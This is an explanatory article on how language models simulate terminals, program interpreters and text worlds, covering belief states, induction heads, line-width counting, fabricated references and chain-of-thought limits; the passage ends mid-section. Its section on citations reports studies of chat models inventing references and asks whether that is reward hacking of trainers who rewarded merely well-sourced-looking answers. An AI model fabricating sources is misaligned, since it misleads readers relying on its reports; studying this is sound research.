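# How language models simulate terminals, interpreters, text worlds and other processes

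## How predicting text becomes running a process

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text continues. Most people use one as a chatbot, where the text is a conversation. Machines also produce a good deal of the world's text, including command-line logs, error messages, program output and records of text adventure games. A model that has learned to continue such text can also produce the output of a computer that does not exist, one command after another. People have used language models as terminals, program interpreters, game worlds and search engines, and some developers now train models specifically to simulate these systems so that other AI systems can practise on them.

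In December 2022, days after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT, Jonas Degrave got it to imitate a Linux terminal with a plain request. (Linux is an operating system, and a terminal is the window where a user types commands to it and reads the results.) Maddison, in *ChatGPT is now pretending to be a Linux machine*, identifies Degrave as a researcher at the AI laboratory DeepMind. The request began "I want you to act as a Linux terminal." Degrave told ChatGPT to reply only with what the terminal would show, inside a single code block, without explanations and without typing commands of its own. He would put anything he wanted to say in English in curly brackets. His first command was `pwd`, which on a real machine prints the name of the current directory.

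ChatGPT replied with a directory. Degrave listed the contents of the home directory, had ChatGPT create a file of jokes there, and then asked to see the file. ChatGPT displayed the jokes. Later commands ran a short program for prime numbers, returned a software version newer than the model's training data, and reached an imagined internet. The programmer Simon Willison (2022), who linked to the session on 5 December, found the responses surprisingly realistic.

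Degrave chose what to publish, so the session can't be used to measure how often this works. It is still a good example of how this works, because there was no Linux machine, disk or file of jokes behind the output.

### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short chunks of text. A common word is usually a single token, while a file path may take several. Given a stretch of text, all the network does is compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written p(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ).

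During training, a program runs the network over an enormous collection of documents and checks its prediction at every position. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that came next, so a confident wrong prediction gets a large penalty. The program then adjusts the network's internal numbers to reduce the penalty. Suppose one document records somebody typing `cd /tmp`, which moves to the directory `/tmp`, and then `pwd`. The next line is `/tmp`. A network that gives `/tmp` a high probability there gets a smaller penalty than one that has learned only that some directory follows `pwd`. Maddison thinks ChatGPT's training text probably included extracts from Linux manuals and logs of real shell sessions.

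A small program around the network turns its predictions into a session by running a loop. The program draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and puts the longer text through the network again. The loop stops when the program draws a special token that marks the end of a reply. When the user types another command, the program adds it to the text and resumes the loop. The transcript is the text that the model's prediction depends on at a given moment, including the model's own earlier output.

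When ChatGPT created the file, the jokes went into the transcript as ordinary text. The transcript stored them, as a disk would on a real computer. To show the file later, the model had to give high probability to the same words that had appeared a few exchanges earlier.

LangChain's *ChatGPT Clone*, a page in the documentation of a software library for building on language models, reconstructs the session by feeding Degrave's instruction to a model through a template. The template is one long text with a slot for the history, a slot for the new command, and then the word "Assistant:", after which the model continues. The example keeps only the last two exchanges in the history slot. Files in the session exist only in this text, so a file from three commands ago is lost unless a later exchange has repeated its contents.

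The same example sets the "temperature", which controls how the loop draws tokens, to zero, so the loop always takes the most probable token. At higher settings it sometimes takes a less probable one, so the same opening command can lead to different machines on different runs, with different files in the home directory. The machine's details are then in the transcript, and every later prediction depends on them.

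### Base models and chat models

Degrave could ask for a terminal because the model had been through a second round of training. A model that has had only the first round, next-token prediction on documents, is usually called a base model, the term used in *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026). If its transcript ends with a question, a base model may continue with an answer or with more questions, because some documents are exam papers. To get a terminal from a base model, the user writes the first lines of a terminal log and lets the loop continue it.

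A base model can act as an assistant in the same way. The user writes the opening of a dialogue between a person and a helpful AI, and the model writes the AI's next turn. Marks and colleagues mention an early version from 2021 that put fourteen sample conversations before the real one to show the model what kind of document it was continuing.

A chat model is a base model trained further to answer as an assistant. For ChatGPT, OpenAI started from a model in its GPT-3.5 series. It took conversations that human trainers had held with the chatbot, sampled several versions of a reply, and asked the trainers to rank them. OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores replies, and then used reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot towards replies with high scores.

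Chat training changes the model's probabilities but not the loop. A base model's probabilities estimate how a document of this kind would continue. A chat model's probabilities are shifted towards what trainers preferred, which in most conversations is friendly prose with explanations. Much of the wording in Degrave's prompt counteracts this tendency. An instruction not to add explanations is less necessary when a base model is continuing a terminal log, because terminal output in logs doesn't include them.

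### The rule and the things it produces

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed distinguishing between a simulator and a simulacrum (plural simulacra). The simulator is the trained model, seen as a rule that extends any transcript. A simulacrum is a particular thing that appears in the text when the rule runs, such as a person, a terminal or a game world. The word "ChatGPT" doesn't separate the two, even in a natural description such as Maddison's later headline that ChatGPT pretended to be a Linux machine.

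janus compares the simulator to the laws of physics. Those laws govern a student sitting an exam as they govern everything else, yet if the student fails, nobody concludes that physics is bad at the subject. Another student, under the same laws, passes. The knowledge belongs to the arrangement of matter that is taking the exam. In the same way, a terminal that gets a command wrong under one prompt is a fact about that terminal, and the same model may produce a better one from a different opening. This matters for reading any test of simulated processes, because a test always scores a model together with a prompt.

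janus's other comparison is with Conway's Game of Life. This is a grid of cells, each alive or dead, with one fixed rule: how many of a cell's eight neighbours are alive decides whether it is alive at the next step. Start from the right five cells and a small shape, the glider, crawls diagonally across the grid. The rule makes no mention of gliders. It applies to every cell in the same way, and the glider is a pattern that persists under it. On janus's account the Linux terminal stands to ChatGPT roughly as the glider stands to the rule.

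Physics moves rocks as well as people, and janus concludes that simulacra likewise include things without goals as well as things with them. Those that pursue goals, such as a scheming character in a story, are called agentic. When a model predicts the year in a timestamp or the weather in a report, nobody in the text is trying to achieve anything at that point. Most writing about simulacra concerns characters, but Degrave's terminal has no goals. A simulacrum like this, which is not a character, is a simulated process. How well the simulator picture fits chat models is in dispute, and Marks and colleagues, who build on it, are unsure how complete it is.

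The Game of Life comparison fails in an important way for terminals, because a terminal window shows only a few lines from a machine whose file system is mostly out of view. In the Game of Life, the grid is the complete state, so anyone who can see it can work out the next grid.

### The state behind the text

A real machine has a state, written s: the facts that determine how it responds next, such as which files exist, what they contain and which directory the user is in. The user takes an action a, typically a command. The machine moves to a new state s′ and returns an observation o, the text on the screen. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, write this as a single draw from a probability distribution:

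P(s′, o | s, a)

For most commands, one outcome has nearly all the probability, but a distribution is needed to account for things like clocks and random numbers. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) splits drawing an outcome into two steps, a transition from state s to a new state s′ and then an observation o that depends on s′. Summing over the possible new states gives P(o | s, a), the true distribution of what appears on the screen after command a.

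A language model does not get s. It gets the transcript, which can be written h for history, and the new command, and it predicts

p(o | h, a)

one token at a time, so that the probability of the whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The Qwen Team, the Alibaba group behind the Qwen models, defines a language world model in this way in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026): a generator of text that predicts an environment's next observation from the history and the current action. The formula has no s′ in it. Whatever the command did to the machine has to be worked out again from the text each time it matters.

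Long and colleagues show why this is delicate with an example. A user displays a file with `cat report.txt`, which puts its contents in the transcript, and then deletes it with `rm report.txt`. A Linux machine prints nothing when the deletion succeeds, so the transcript gains only a short command even though the file is gone. If the user types `cat report.txt` again, a real machine returns an error. But the file's text is still in the model's transcript after the earlier `cat` command, and copying it would be the easy continuation. Copying is also what made Degrave's joke file work. To return the error, the model has to give the silent deletion more weight than the visible text.

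In that case the transcript does settle the answer, and a good enough predictor will find it. Now change the example so that nobody has mentioned `report.txt` before. The real machine either has the file or does not. The transcript is compatible with both, and no amount of skill at prediction will recover the fact. The best a predictor can do is to weigh up the states that the machine might be in:

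p(o | h, a) = Σₛ p(s | h) · P(o | s, a)

The term p(s | h) is the belief state, a probability for each possible state given everything seen so far. *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026) treats text environments as partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of acting on a system whose state is hidden. The belief state is then a sufficient statistic of the history, which means that a predictor that has it learns nothing more from the rest of the transcript. The paper adds that a predictor can work with less than the full belief state, because it only has to distinguish histories that lead to different future observations.

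Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, tested whether training on next tokens gives a network anything like a belief state, using processes small enough to solve exactly. Their simplest illustration emits a 0, then a 1, then the result of a coin flip, and repeats. An observer who knows this but arrives in the middle starts with one chance in three for each position in the cycle. If the first symbol is a 1, the position that emits 0 could not have produced it, the position that emits 1 was certain to, and the coin flip had an even chance. The odds are therefore two to one that the coin flip comes next rather than the 0. If the second symbol is also a 1, it must have been the coin flip, and the observer now knows that a 0 follows. To predict the next symbol, the observer has to work out where the process is in its cycle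 as well as know its rules.

The general update uses the same quantities as the formula for a terminal, except for the action. For each symbol x, a table T⁽ˣ⁾ holds the joint probability of emitting x and moving to each new state, from each current state. If η is the row of current beliefs, the new beliefs after seeing x are ηT⁽ˣ⁾, rescaled to add up to one.

Shai and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to predict the next symbol of such processes. They found that a linear function of the network's internal activations could recover the correct beliefs, even for a three-state process whose possible beliefs form an intricate fractal. The fractal disappeared when they shuffled which beliefs went with which inputs. They also tested a process with 36 distinct belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only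 in what they predict for later ones. Distances between the network's internal representations matched distances between the true beliefs closely (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-symbol predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). So the network had kept distinctions that did not yet affect its predictions. Whether a file has been deleted is a distinction of this kind right after the deletion. These were toy processes with a handful of hidden states, though, and a file system has a great many more. The result shows that next-token training can produce this kind of tracking, but not that a given chat model correctly tracks the state of a Linux machine.

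When the model loses track of the state, its mistake joins the transcript and affects later predictions. If it prints the deleted report, later output will continue as though the file had never been deleted. Long and colleagues describe a case from ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. An AI player typed a `put` command that the real game does not accept. The simulating model reported that the object was now in place, and its later output stayed consistent with that report, through to the player's success at the task. Nothing inside the simulation contradicted the false step, but the same commands failed when the researchers replayed them in the real game.

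### Three standards for a match

Fidelity is how closely simulated output, and what follows from it, matches the real system. It would be unreasonable to require an exact match everywhere, since even a perfect predictor cannot recover facts that the transcript leaves open. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, the Qwen Team built a benchmark in which another language model compares predicted observations with real ones. To account for this problem, the team sorted output into three kinds and set a separate standard for each.

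| Kind of output | Examples | What fixes the real value | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic content | text printed by `echo`, results of arithmetic, files written during the session | the transcript and the command | exact match |
| Pre-existing environment content | versions of installed software, files that were there beforehand | the machine before the session began | right format, plausible value |
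| Runtime metadata | process numbers, timestamps, memory addresses | accidents of the particular run | right format, value in range |

The command `echo hello` has only one correct output. A simulator can't tell which patch version of the compiler `gcc` a particular machine has, so the benchmark requires only a plausible version number. Linux also assigns a process number to every running program. In the Qwen Team's example, the real number was 18204 and the simulated one was 42731, which is equally acceptable.

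One command can mix all three. For example, `ls -l` lists the files in a directory with their sizes and dates. If the user has just created a file by writing a known sentence into it, its name and size in bytes follow from the transcript. Other files in the listing may have been there from the start. The time beside each new file depends on when the command that created it ran.

The standard for correct output can also change during a session. The model can give any plausible number the first time a user asks for the version of `gcc`. That number is then in the transcript, so giving a different one two commands later is an error, even though neither came from a real machine. Timestamps can take any value within a range, but a file should not be older than the directory the user created to hold it.

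A user can also specify details of the machine in advance. The Qwen Team's terminal prompts may open with a description of the machine. One example specifies Ubuntu 22.04.3, Python 3.10.12, gcc 11.4.0 and a disk with 41 of its 64 gigabytes free. With that description in the transcript, a question about the Python version belongs in the first row of the table instead of the second. Degrave's prompt specified only "Linux", so the model had to fill in plausible details for almost everything else about the machine.

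The standards in the table apply to text on the screen, but fidelity also covers a command's consequences. The correct output of `rm report.txt` is empty, so a model that prints nothing matches the real machine at that step, whether or not its later predictions reflect the deletion. An error would show up only when a later command involves the file.

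## Reproducing the form of a document

A simulated terminal must first look like a terminal, and a few characters determine most of its appearance. If a transcript begins with `anna@kestrel:~$`, the kind of prompt a Linux machine prints when it is ready for a command, a command will probably follow, then some output, then the same prompt again. If a table opens with the row `file,size,modified`, every later row should have three fields, with a number in the second and a date in the third. The line `\documentclass{article}` is almost always followed by source text for LaTeX, a typesetting system common in mathematics.

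The model assigns probabilities to the kinds of document the text could belong to, as it does with the possible hidden states of a machine, and a header shifts nearly all the probability to one kind. This explains how the model reproduces conventions shared by all terminal logs or all LaTeX files. It has to infer conventions specific to one document, such as the machine's name, from the transcript.

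### Copying from earlier in the text

Transformers do this with attention. At each position in the text, a component called an attention head compares a query computed from that position with a key computed from each earlier one, and copies information from wherever the match is best. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied a type of head that continues repeated patterns. Take a short log that breaks off in its third line:

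```
09:14:02 kestrel-7 backup started
09:14:31 kestrel-7 backup finished
09:20:02 kestrel
```

Suppose `kestrel` and `-7` are one token each. In an early layer, one head attends from every token to the token just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The activations at each `-7` now also record that `kestrel` came before. In a later layer, the induction head attends from the last token in the log, `kestrel`, to the positions where `kestrel` is recorded as the previous token. These are the two earlier `-7`s, and the head copies them, which makes `-7` more probable as the next token.

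In general, if A was followed by B earlier in the text, the head makes B more likely after the next A. This works for any A and B, so the machine's name doesn't have to appear in any training document. The mechanism requires two heads in different layers, which is why Olsson and colleagues found no induction heads in single-layer networks.

Literal copying is of limited use in this log, though. In the earlier lines, `backup` is followed once by `started` and once by `finished`, so copying alone doesn't determine which comes next. Each new timestamp should also have the same layout as the earlier ones but show a different time. Olsson and colleagues argue, with examples from translation, that in larger models the same heads also match tokens that are merely similar, and complete the pattern with something similar to what followed before. In a log, this kind of matching could reproduce "two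 digits, then a colon" without copying the digits.

The researchers followed 34 transformers through training and switched off individual attention heads more than 50,000 times in total. Induction heads formed in a narrow window early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. In the same window, the models gained most of their ability to use the preceding text to predict later tokens better than earlier ones. The evidence that induction heads cause most of this ability is strong for small networks with only attention layers, but the researchers stress that it is mainly correlational for large models.

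### Counting to the end of a line

Some conventions are never stated in the text, so a model can't copy them. For example, email archives, court rulings and source code often keep to a maximum line width. To break lines in the right places, a model has to track how many characters are on each line, even though its input is a series of tokens that don't include their lengths.

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model from Anthropic, does this. They rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted line breaks in the right places with high probability at every width. In their main example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has used 42. The next word, "aluminum.", needs ten with its leading space, so the correct next token is a newline.

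The model first estimates how many characters the line has used. The numbers that represent each token include information about its length, learned in training. Several attention heads in the first layer look back to the last newline, and each makes a rough estimate by counting about four characters for every token since then, with a correction for long or short tokens. The heads cover different stretches of the line, and the sum of their outputs is a better estimate than any single head's. Heads in the next layer refine this estimate.

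The network represents the count as a position on a curve that twists through about six dimensions of its activations, rather than as one number that goes up. On a straight scale, 150 counts would either crowd together or need some very large values. The network can also rotate a curve, and the next step depends on this rotation.

At every newline, the model records the length of the line that just ended. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads, called boundary heads, that rotate the curve for the current character count until it lines up with the curve for line width, at a small offset. For example, a count of 45 then matches best with a newline that ended a 50-character line. The head therefore attends strongly to that newline just when the current line is almost full. The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous, but the combined outputs of several heads with different offsets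 indicate how many characters are left.

Late in the network, the model combines this remainder with the length of the word it is about to predict. It represents the two quantities in nearly perpendicular directions, so one flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary ranked a position that needed a newline above one that didn't 91% of the time.

A quantity can be readable in the activations without the model using it, so the researchers also tested what happened when they changed the activations. Deleting the six dimensions that hold the character count made predictions much worse where a newline came next and had little effect elsewhere. In the aluminum example, replacing the activations that hold the count with the average activations for a different count changed whether the model broke the line.

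The researchers also predicted a mistake the model would make. In git diffs, which list changes to code, the string `@@` marks a place where a count of the line may have to restart, and some of the counting heads attend to it. Inserting `@@` into the aluminum example, which has nothing to do with code, drew the same heads away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings they inserted, most left the newline as the top prediction, and the few that seriously disrupted it mostly looked like code or delimiters. A convention from one kind of document can therefore interfere with predictions in another.

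This is unusually good evidence that a model computes a formal property instead of guessing it from surface cues. However, it covers only one task in one model, and how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines is still unexplained. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on open-weight models, reports that size alone does not determine how well a model places newlines.

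### Karpathy's networks

Ten years earlier, Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, had found a network that tracks its position along a line. They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one character at a time and carries forward a fixed-size set of numbers instead of looking back with attention. One of those numbers jumped to a high value at each newline and fell with every character until the next newline. Others switched on inside quotation marks, comments or brackets. One kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed corrections back over only 100.

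The blog post *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks* (Karpathy, 2015) includes text generated by a recurrent network trained on raw Wikipedia files. The network produced links in double brackets, section headings, lists and a Yahoo web address that did not exist. It also wrote a complete record of a page revision in XML, a format that marks each field with an opening and a closing tag, and closed every tag in the right order. It made up the record's page number, 865, and the time of the edit, 18:14:12 on 3 August 2002.

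Another network, trained on the source of an algebraic geometry textbook, wrote LaTeX that compiled after a few manual repairs. The resulting pages looked like lemmas and proofs. A third, trained on 474 megabytes of code from the Linux repository, wrote C with tidy indentation, matching brackets and scattered comments. When it occasionally began a new file, it reproduced the standard GNU licence, listed the files to include, defined some macros and then wrote functions, which is the usual order in real files.

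The mistakes tended to occur where two distant parts of the text had to agree. One LaTeX sample opened a proof and closed it as a lemma. The C code used variables it had never declared and returned values from functions declared as returning nothing. Karpathy attributed such mistakes to this distance and found them less common in larger and better models. Whether a variable exists depends on the earlier text, much like whether a file exists in a simulated terminal, so these networks were already better at reproducing the look of code than at tracking its state.

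### References to papers that do not exist

Nobody would have mistaken that geometry for mathematics, but the content current models put into a format usually makes sense, so finding what is false requires checking it against the outside world. How much false content matters depends on the format. Any plausible timestamp will do in a simulated log, but a reference in a bibliography is useless unless the paper exists.

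In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how often models produce references to real papers. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, replaced one reference in each with a placeholder, and asked 26 models for the full reference, including title, authors, journal, year and an identifier. The models were released between March 2023 and May 2026, and none had web search. The researchers searched four indexes for each title and checked whether the identifier led to the same paper. They did not test whether a model recovered the original reference, because 50 of the 69 were themselves fabrications in the published papers.

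Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% had a title that matched no indexed paper, and 14.9% were correct in every field checked. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses had a title with no match and 31.8% were correct in every field. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with every field correct in 54.6% of its responses, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.1%. Ministral 3B, a small model from Mistral, invented the paper in 98.4% of its responses.

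Some fields were wrong much more often than others. Where both the title and an identifier led to the same real paper, the journal was right in 97.1% of references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was correct and the model had made up the rest, probably because other papers mention a work as "Smith et al.", so the first author's name appears far more often in the training text than the fifth's. Identifiers fail in a similar way. One response gave the exact title of a real study of fat tissue around the heart, with a PubMed number that belonged to a paper on orthodontics. *MuninAI* (2026), which describes a research assistant built on language models, cites a test of generated bibliography entries by Rao and Callison-Burch. In that test, the DOI, a publication's permanent identifier, was consistently the least accurate field.

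References labeled "fabricated" can range from real papers to ones that resemble nothing in the indexes. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, collected 69,557 references from ten models and scored each from 0 to 100 for its resemblance to an indexed paper. Naser counted anything under 80 as hallucinated, for an overall rate of 42%. But more than half of the hallucinated references scored between 65 and 79, and when another model with web search checked 75 from that band, it found that 71 were real. If the whole band counts as real, the rate falls to 17%. Only 6% of the references Naser counted as hallucinated resembled nothing in the indexes. Topaz and colleagues required a title similarity of 0.90, so they would also count a reference to a real paper as fabricated if its title was badly garbled.

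Naser also ran the same prompts three times. References that a model gave in only one run matched a real paper 28.6% of the time, against 88.9% for those it gave in two or three. One would expect this if the training text determines some references, while for others the model samples a new, plausible one each time.

Language models also tend to credit invented references to prominent researchers. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched 2.5 million papers for references with non-existent titles, and subtracted the rate at which references had failed to match before language models came into use. They estimate that 146,932 invented references entered four large collections of papers in 2025. The real researchers credited with these references had on average 69% more publications than those credited with comparable real references.

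A model that has seen many web addresses from a newspaper can also compose a new one in the same style. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, tested links from ten systems that could search the web. They looked up every dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and counted it as invented if the archive had no copy. The share of links counted as invented ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 13.3% for the deep research version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, both now older models. The archive is incomplete, so some of these pages may have existed. For four OpenAI models, however, the archive had no copy of any dead link, which is hard to explain by pages going offline. Evidently, models with a search tool still sometimes compose an address instead of copying one.

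### Why form comes first

Training penalizes prediction errors on every token, and the tokens that make up a format recur in every document of that kind. The model learns from every reference list in the training text that a year follows the authors, but only a few documents show who the fourth author of a given paper was. The transcript also supplies much of the form, because the earlier entries in a list show how the next one should look. Induction heads can copy the format from those entries, but attending to them can't supply an author's name that they don't contain.

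Karpathy recorded the order in which a network learned by sampling from it every hundred steps as it trained on *War and Peace*. After 100 steps it wrote random letters with spaces between them. By 300 it was starting to use quotation marks and full stops, and by 500 it could spell "we" and "His". Names and longer words were mostly right by about 2,000, and topics that ran over several words came much later. That was one small network, but the results for references show a similar pattern. Only 359 of the nearly 25,000 responses that Topaz and colleagues collected were empty or fragmentary. The share that led to a real paper rose from 0.9% for the smallest of three Qwen3 models to 12.9% for the largest, and the smallest model did worst for every developer with models of several sizes.

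A model can write a false value instead of leaving a gap even when its probabilities are correct. Suppose it has no information about the last eight digits of an identifier. The best possible prediction for each position gives every digit from 0 to 9 a one in ten chance. The sampling loop still draws eight digits, and they are all correct only about once in a hundred million runs. An admission of ignorance is also unlikely to get much probability, because published reference lists don't break off to say that the writer has forgotten the other authors.

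### What chat training changes

Habits of form survive chat training. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a chat model, still counts characters, and `@@` still disrupts its count. Chat training changes when a model produces a given format, and occasionally whether the model fills it in.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared base models with chat models made from them. The models had between 8 and 70 billion parameters and came from three families built on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2. Each model answered 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions had no correct source. With no further instruction, chat models gave at least one false citation in an estimated 34% of answers. Asking for at least two citations raised this rate to 74%, but lowered the base models' rate from 9% to under 1%.

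The base models' low fabrication rates don't show that they are more careful, because they seldom cited anything. The OLMo 2 base model gave citations in 5% of its answers, against 76% for the finished chat model. Naboulsi interprets the low rates partly as a failure to follow the instruction, and a larger base model added later did fabricate more when asked for citations. The prompt, a question followed by a request for sources, also didn't look much like a bibliography. A fairer test would give the base model the start of a reference list, including the first entry, and let it continue, as Karpathy's networks did with wiki markup.

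For chat models, Naboulsi checked whether longer answers left more room for citations. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised fabrication by 28 percentage points less than asking for citations did in the main analysis, and by 13 points less in a stricter one. It is less certain why asking for citations raises fabrication. Trainers who don't look up references may have rewarded answers that only looked well sourced, and in a side experiment, a scoring model that saw only the surface features of citations scored the chat models' answers higher 86% of the time. But a model that simply follows instructions would behave in much the same way, and Naboulsi concludes that the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

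Chat training can also teach a model to decline to fill in the format. In the biomedical test by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of requests because it could not give reliable details, and it had the lowest rate of invented papers, 10.2% of all responses. When it did answer, 21.3% of the papers were invented. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the time, and the other 24 models hardly ever did. Declining works in a conversation, where a sentence of explanation is a normal reply. Degrave's instructions to ChatGPT ruled it out because they allowed only what a terminal would print, which for a version request is a version number.

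## Predicting what a program will output

A program's code and input usually allow only one correct output, whereas a model simulating a terminal can make up a version number without contradicting anything. Predicting a program's output is therefore a good test of whether a model can compute, although a correct answer doesn't show how the model reached it.

One command in Degrave's session with ChatGPT shows why. It saved a line of Python to a file and ran it. Spread over several lines, the code in LangChain's reconstruction of the session does this:

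```
primes = []
for n in range(2, 3**10):
    if all(n % d for d in range(2, n)):
        primes.append(n)
print(primes[:10])
```

Here `n % d` is the remainder after dividing n by d. The program keeps only the primes, the numbers that no smaller number except 1 divides evenly. It checks every number from 2 to 59,048 before cutting the list down to its first ten entries, the primes from 2 to 29. Degrave wrote that this took about 30 seconds on his own machine and about 10 in ChatGPT, and that for some applications the virtual machine was already faster than his laptop.

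The laptop calculated more than 150 million remainders. The first ten primes depend on just 134 of them, but the program calculates the rest too. ChatGPT only had to predict the few dozen tokens of a short list, and any reply of that length would have taken about as long. It almost certainly did not check 59,047 numbers. The first ten primes appear in many textbooks and programming tutorials, so ChatGPT could print them just by recognizing that the code finds primes.

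Changing `range(2, n)` to `range(3, n)` would make this a better test. The program would no longer try dividing by 2, so its output would begin 2, 3, 4, 5, 7. The 4 is included because 2 is the only number that would have ruled it out. A model that mistook the code for the usual prime finder would leave the 4 out.

### Three ways to an answer

A model can recall an output, guess it in a single pass through the network, or write out the program's steps until it reaches the end. A short loop shows the difference:

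```
x = 1
for i in range(1, 6):
    x = x * i
print(x)
```

The loop multiplies x by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in turn, and the program prints 120. This is the standard way to compute the factorial of 5, and many documents show 120 after code like this, so a model can recall the answer without multiplying anything.

Now change the third line to `x = x * i - 1`. Recall gives 120, or perhaps 119, and both are wrong.

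To guess the new output in one pass, the model has to start its answer immediately after reading the code, so any calculation has to happen inside the network's layers. Multiplying everything out gives 120 − 120 − 60 − 20 − 5 − 1. None of these terms depends on another, so different parts of the network could compute them in parallel and then combine them, instead of following the order of the loop. The network might also work out only some properties of the answer, such as its sign and possible last digits. Here, x drops below zero in the second round and stays there, so the answer is negative. The last round multiplies by 5 and subtracts 1, so a negative answer has to end in 1 or 6. The correct answer, −86, has both properties, but so do −81 and −91, so a one-pass guess can come from a full calculation, a partial one or luck.

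The third way is to write an execution trace, a step-by-step record of the lines a program runs and the values of its variables:

```
i = 1    x =   1 * 1 - 1 = 0
i = 2    x =   0 * 2 - 1 = -1
i = 3    x =  -1 * 3 - 1 = -4
i = 4    x =  -4 * 4 - 1 = -17
i = 5    x = -17 * 5 - 1 = -86
```

Each line needs only the previous value of x and one small calculation. Once the model has written −17, later predictions can use that number from the transcript. The model still has to recall or guess the result of −17 × 5 − 1, so tracing relies on the other two methods but gives them smaller problems. Some programs are small enough to predict without tracing. In LangChain's reconstruction, the model also ran a one-line function that multiplies a number by five and adds three. The function is unlikely to be in any textbook, but the arithmetic is easy, and the model correctly printed 33 when given 6.

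Degrave had told ChatGPT to reply only with what a terminal would show, which is a program's output and not its steps. ChatGPT therefore couldn't write out a trace and had to recall or guess the output. Reasoning models, which came later, write out their working before they reply, so they can trace a program first and then print only the result.

### The depth of a single pass

Written steps also overcome a mathematical limit. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and in one pass each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced. A longer program gives the network more positions to process in parallel, but no more layers in which one result can build on another.

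Complexity theorists study this kind of limit with circuits. TC⁰ is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve when the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, build on their earlier proof that a transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC⁰.

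TC⁰ includes adding up a long list of numbers, so a problem that a programmer solves with a loop isn't necessarily serial. But the class probably excludes some very simple bookkeeping, such as tracking the order of five cups through a long list of instructions for rearranging them. Each instruction applies to the order that the previous one produced, and nobody knows a general way to skip ahead. The cups are an example of a finite automaton, a machine that has a fixed number of possible states and updates its state after each symbol it reads. A transformer can't simulate every finite automaton on arbitrarily long inputs in one pass unless TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, and the standard conjecture is that the two classes differ.

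Every token the model writes brings another pass through the network, and Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much this adds. Let n be the length of the input and t(n) the number of tokens the model may write before answering. Their main lower bound is

TIME(t(n)) ⊆ CoT(t(n))

The left side is the set of problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t(n) steps. (A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer, in which a head follows a finite table of rules to read and write symbols on an unlimited tape.) The right side is the set of problems that some transformer can solve by writing t(n) tokens. So a transformer can match the machine by writing about one token per step.

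If the number of written tokens grows only with the logarithm of n, the gain is slight at best. If it grows in proportion to n, some transformer can simulate any finite automaton, including the cups. If it can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, meaning those that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

The construction assumes an idealized form of attention that averages evenly over the best-matching positions and ignores all others. It also needs a slightly unusual normalization step and numerical precision that grows slowly with the length of the text. More importantly, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The limit on a single pass concerns inputs that keep getting longer, so it doesn't prevent a network with dozens of layers from getting a five-round loop right in one pass.

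*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested what trained models can do without a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. In one task, which resembles the cups, the model gets a list of rearrangements of five objects, all drawn from a set of 60 rearrangements. It has to name the single rearrangement that has the same effect as applying the whole list in order. A random guess is right one time in 60, and in theory no fixed-depth computation does noticeably better once the list is long enough.

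The researchers trained small transformers, most with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 rearrangements. Models that wrote down the running result after every item solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased this working before the answer. Models that wrote fewer steps than there were items did not solve the task. Models trained to answer directly did well only on short lists, though adding layers let them handle longer ones. Larger open-weight reasoning models, given the same problem in words, also fell to chance without their working.

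He and colleagues ran a similar test on two sets of mathematics problems, and erasing the working lowered reasoning models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. This is weaker evidence, because erasing the working often erases an explicitly written answer too. When the researchers kept only the first part of the working, accuracy depended on how often that part already contained the answer.

### Universality and its conditions

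If written steps add this much power, a language model with unlimited room to write might be able to run any program. Two results show that existing models can do this, though under conditions quite different from an ordinary chat.

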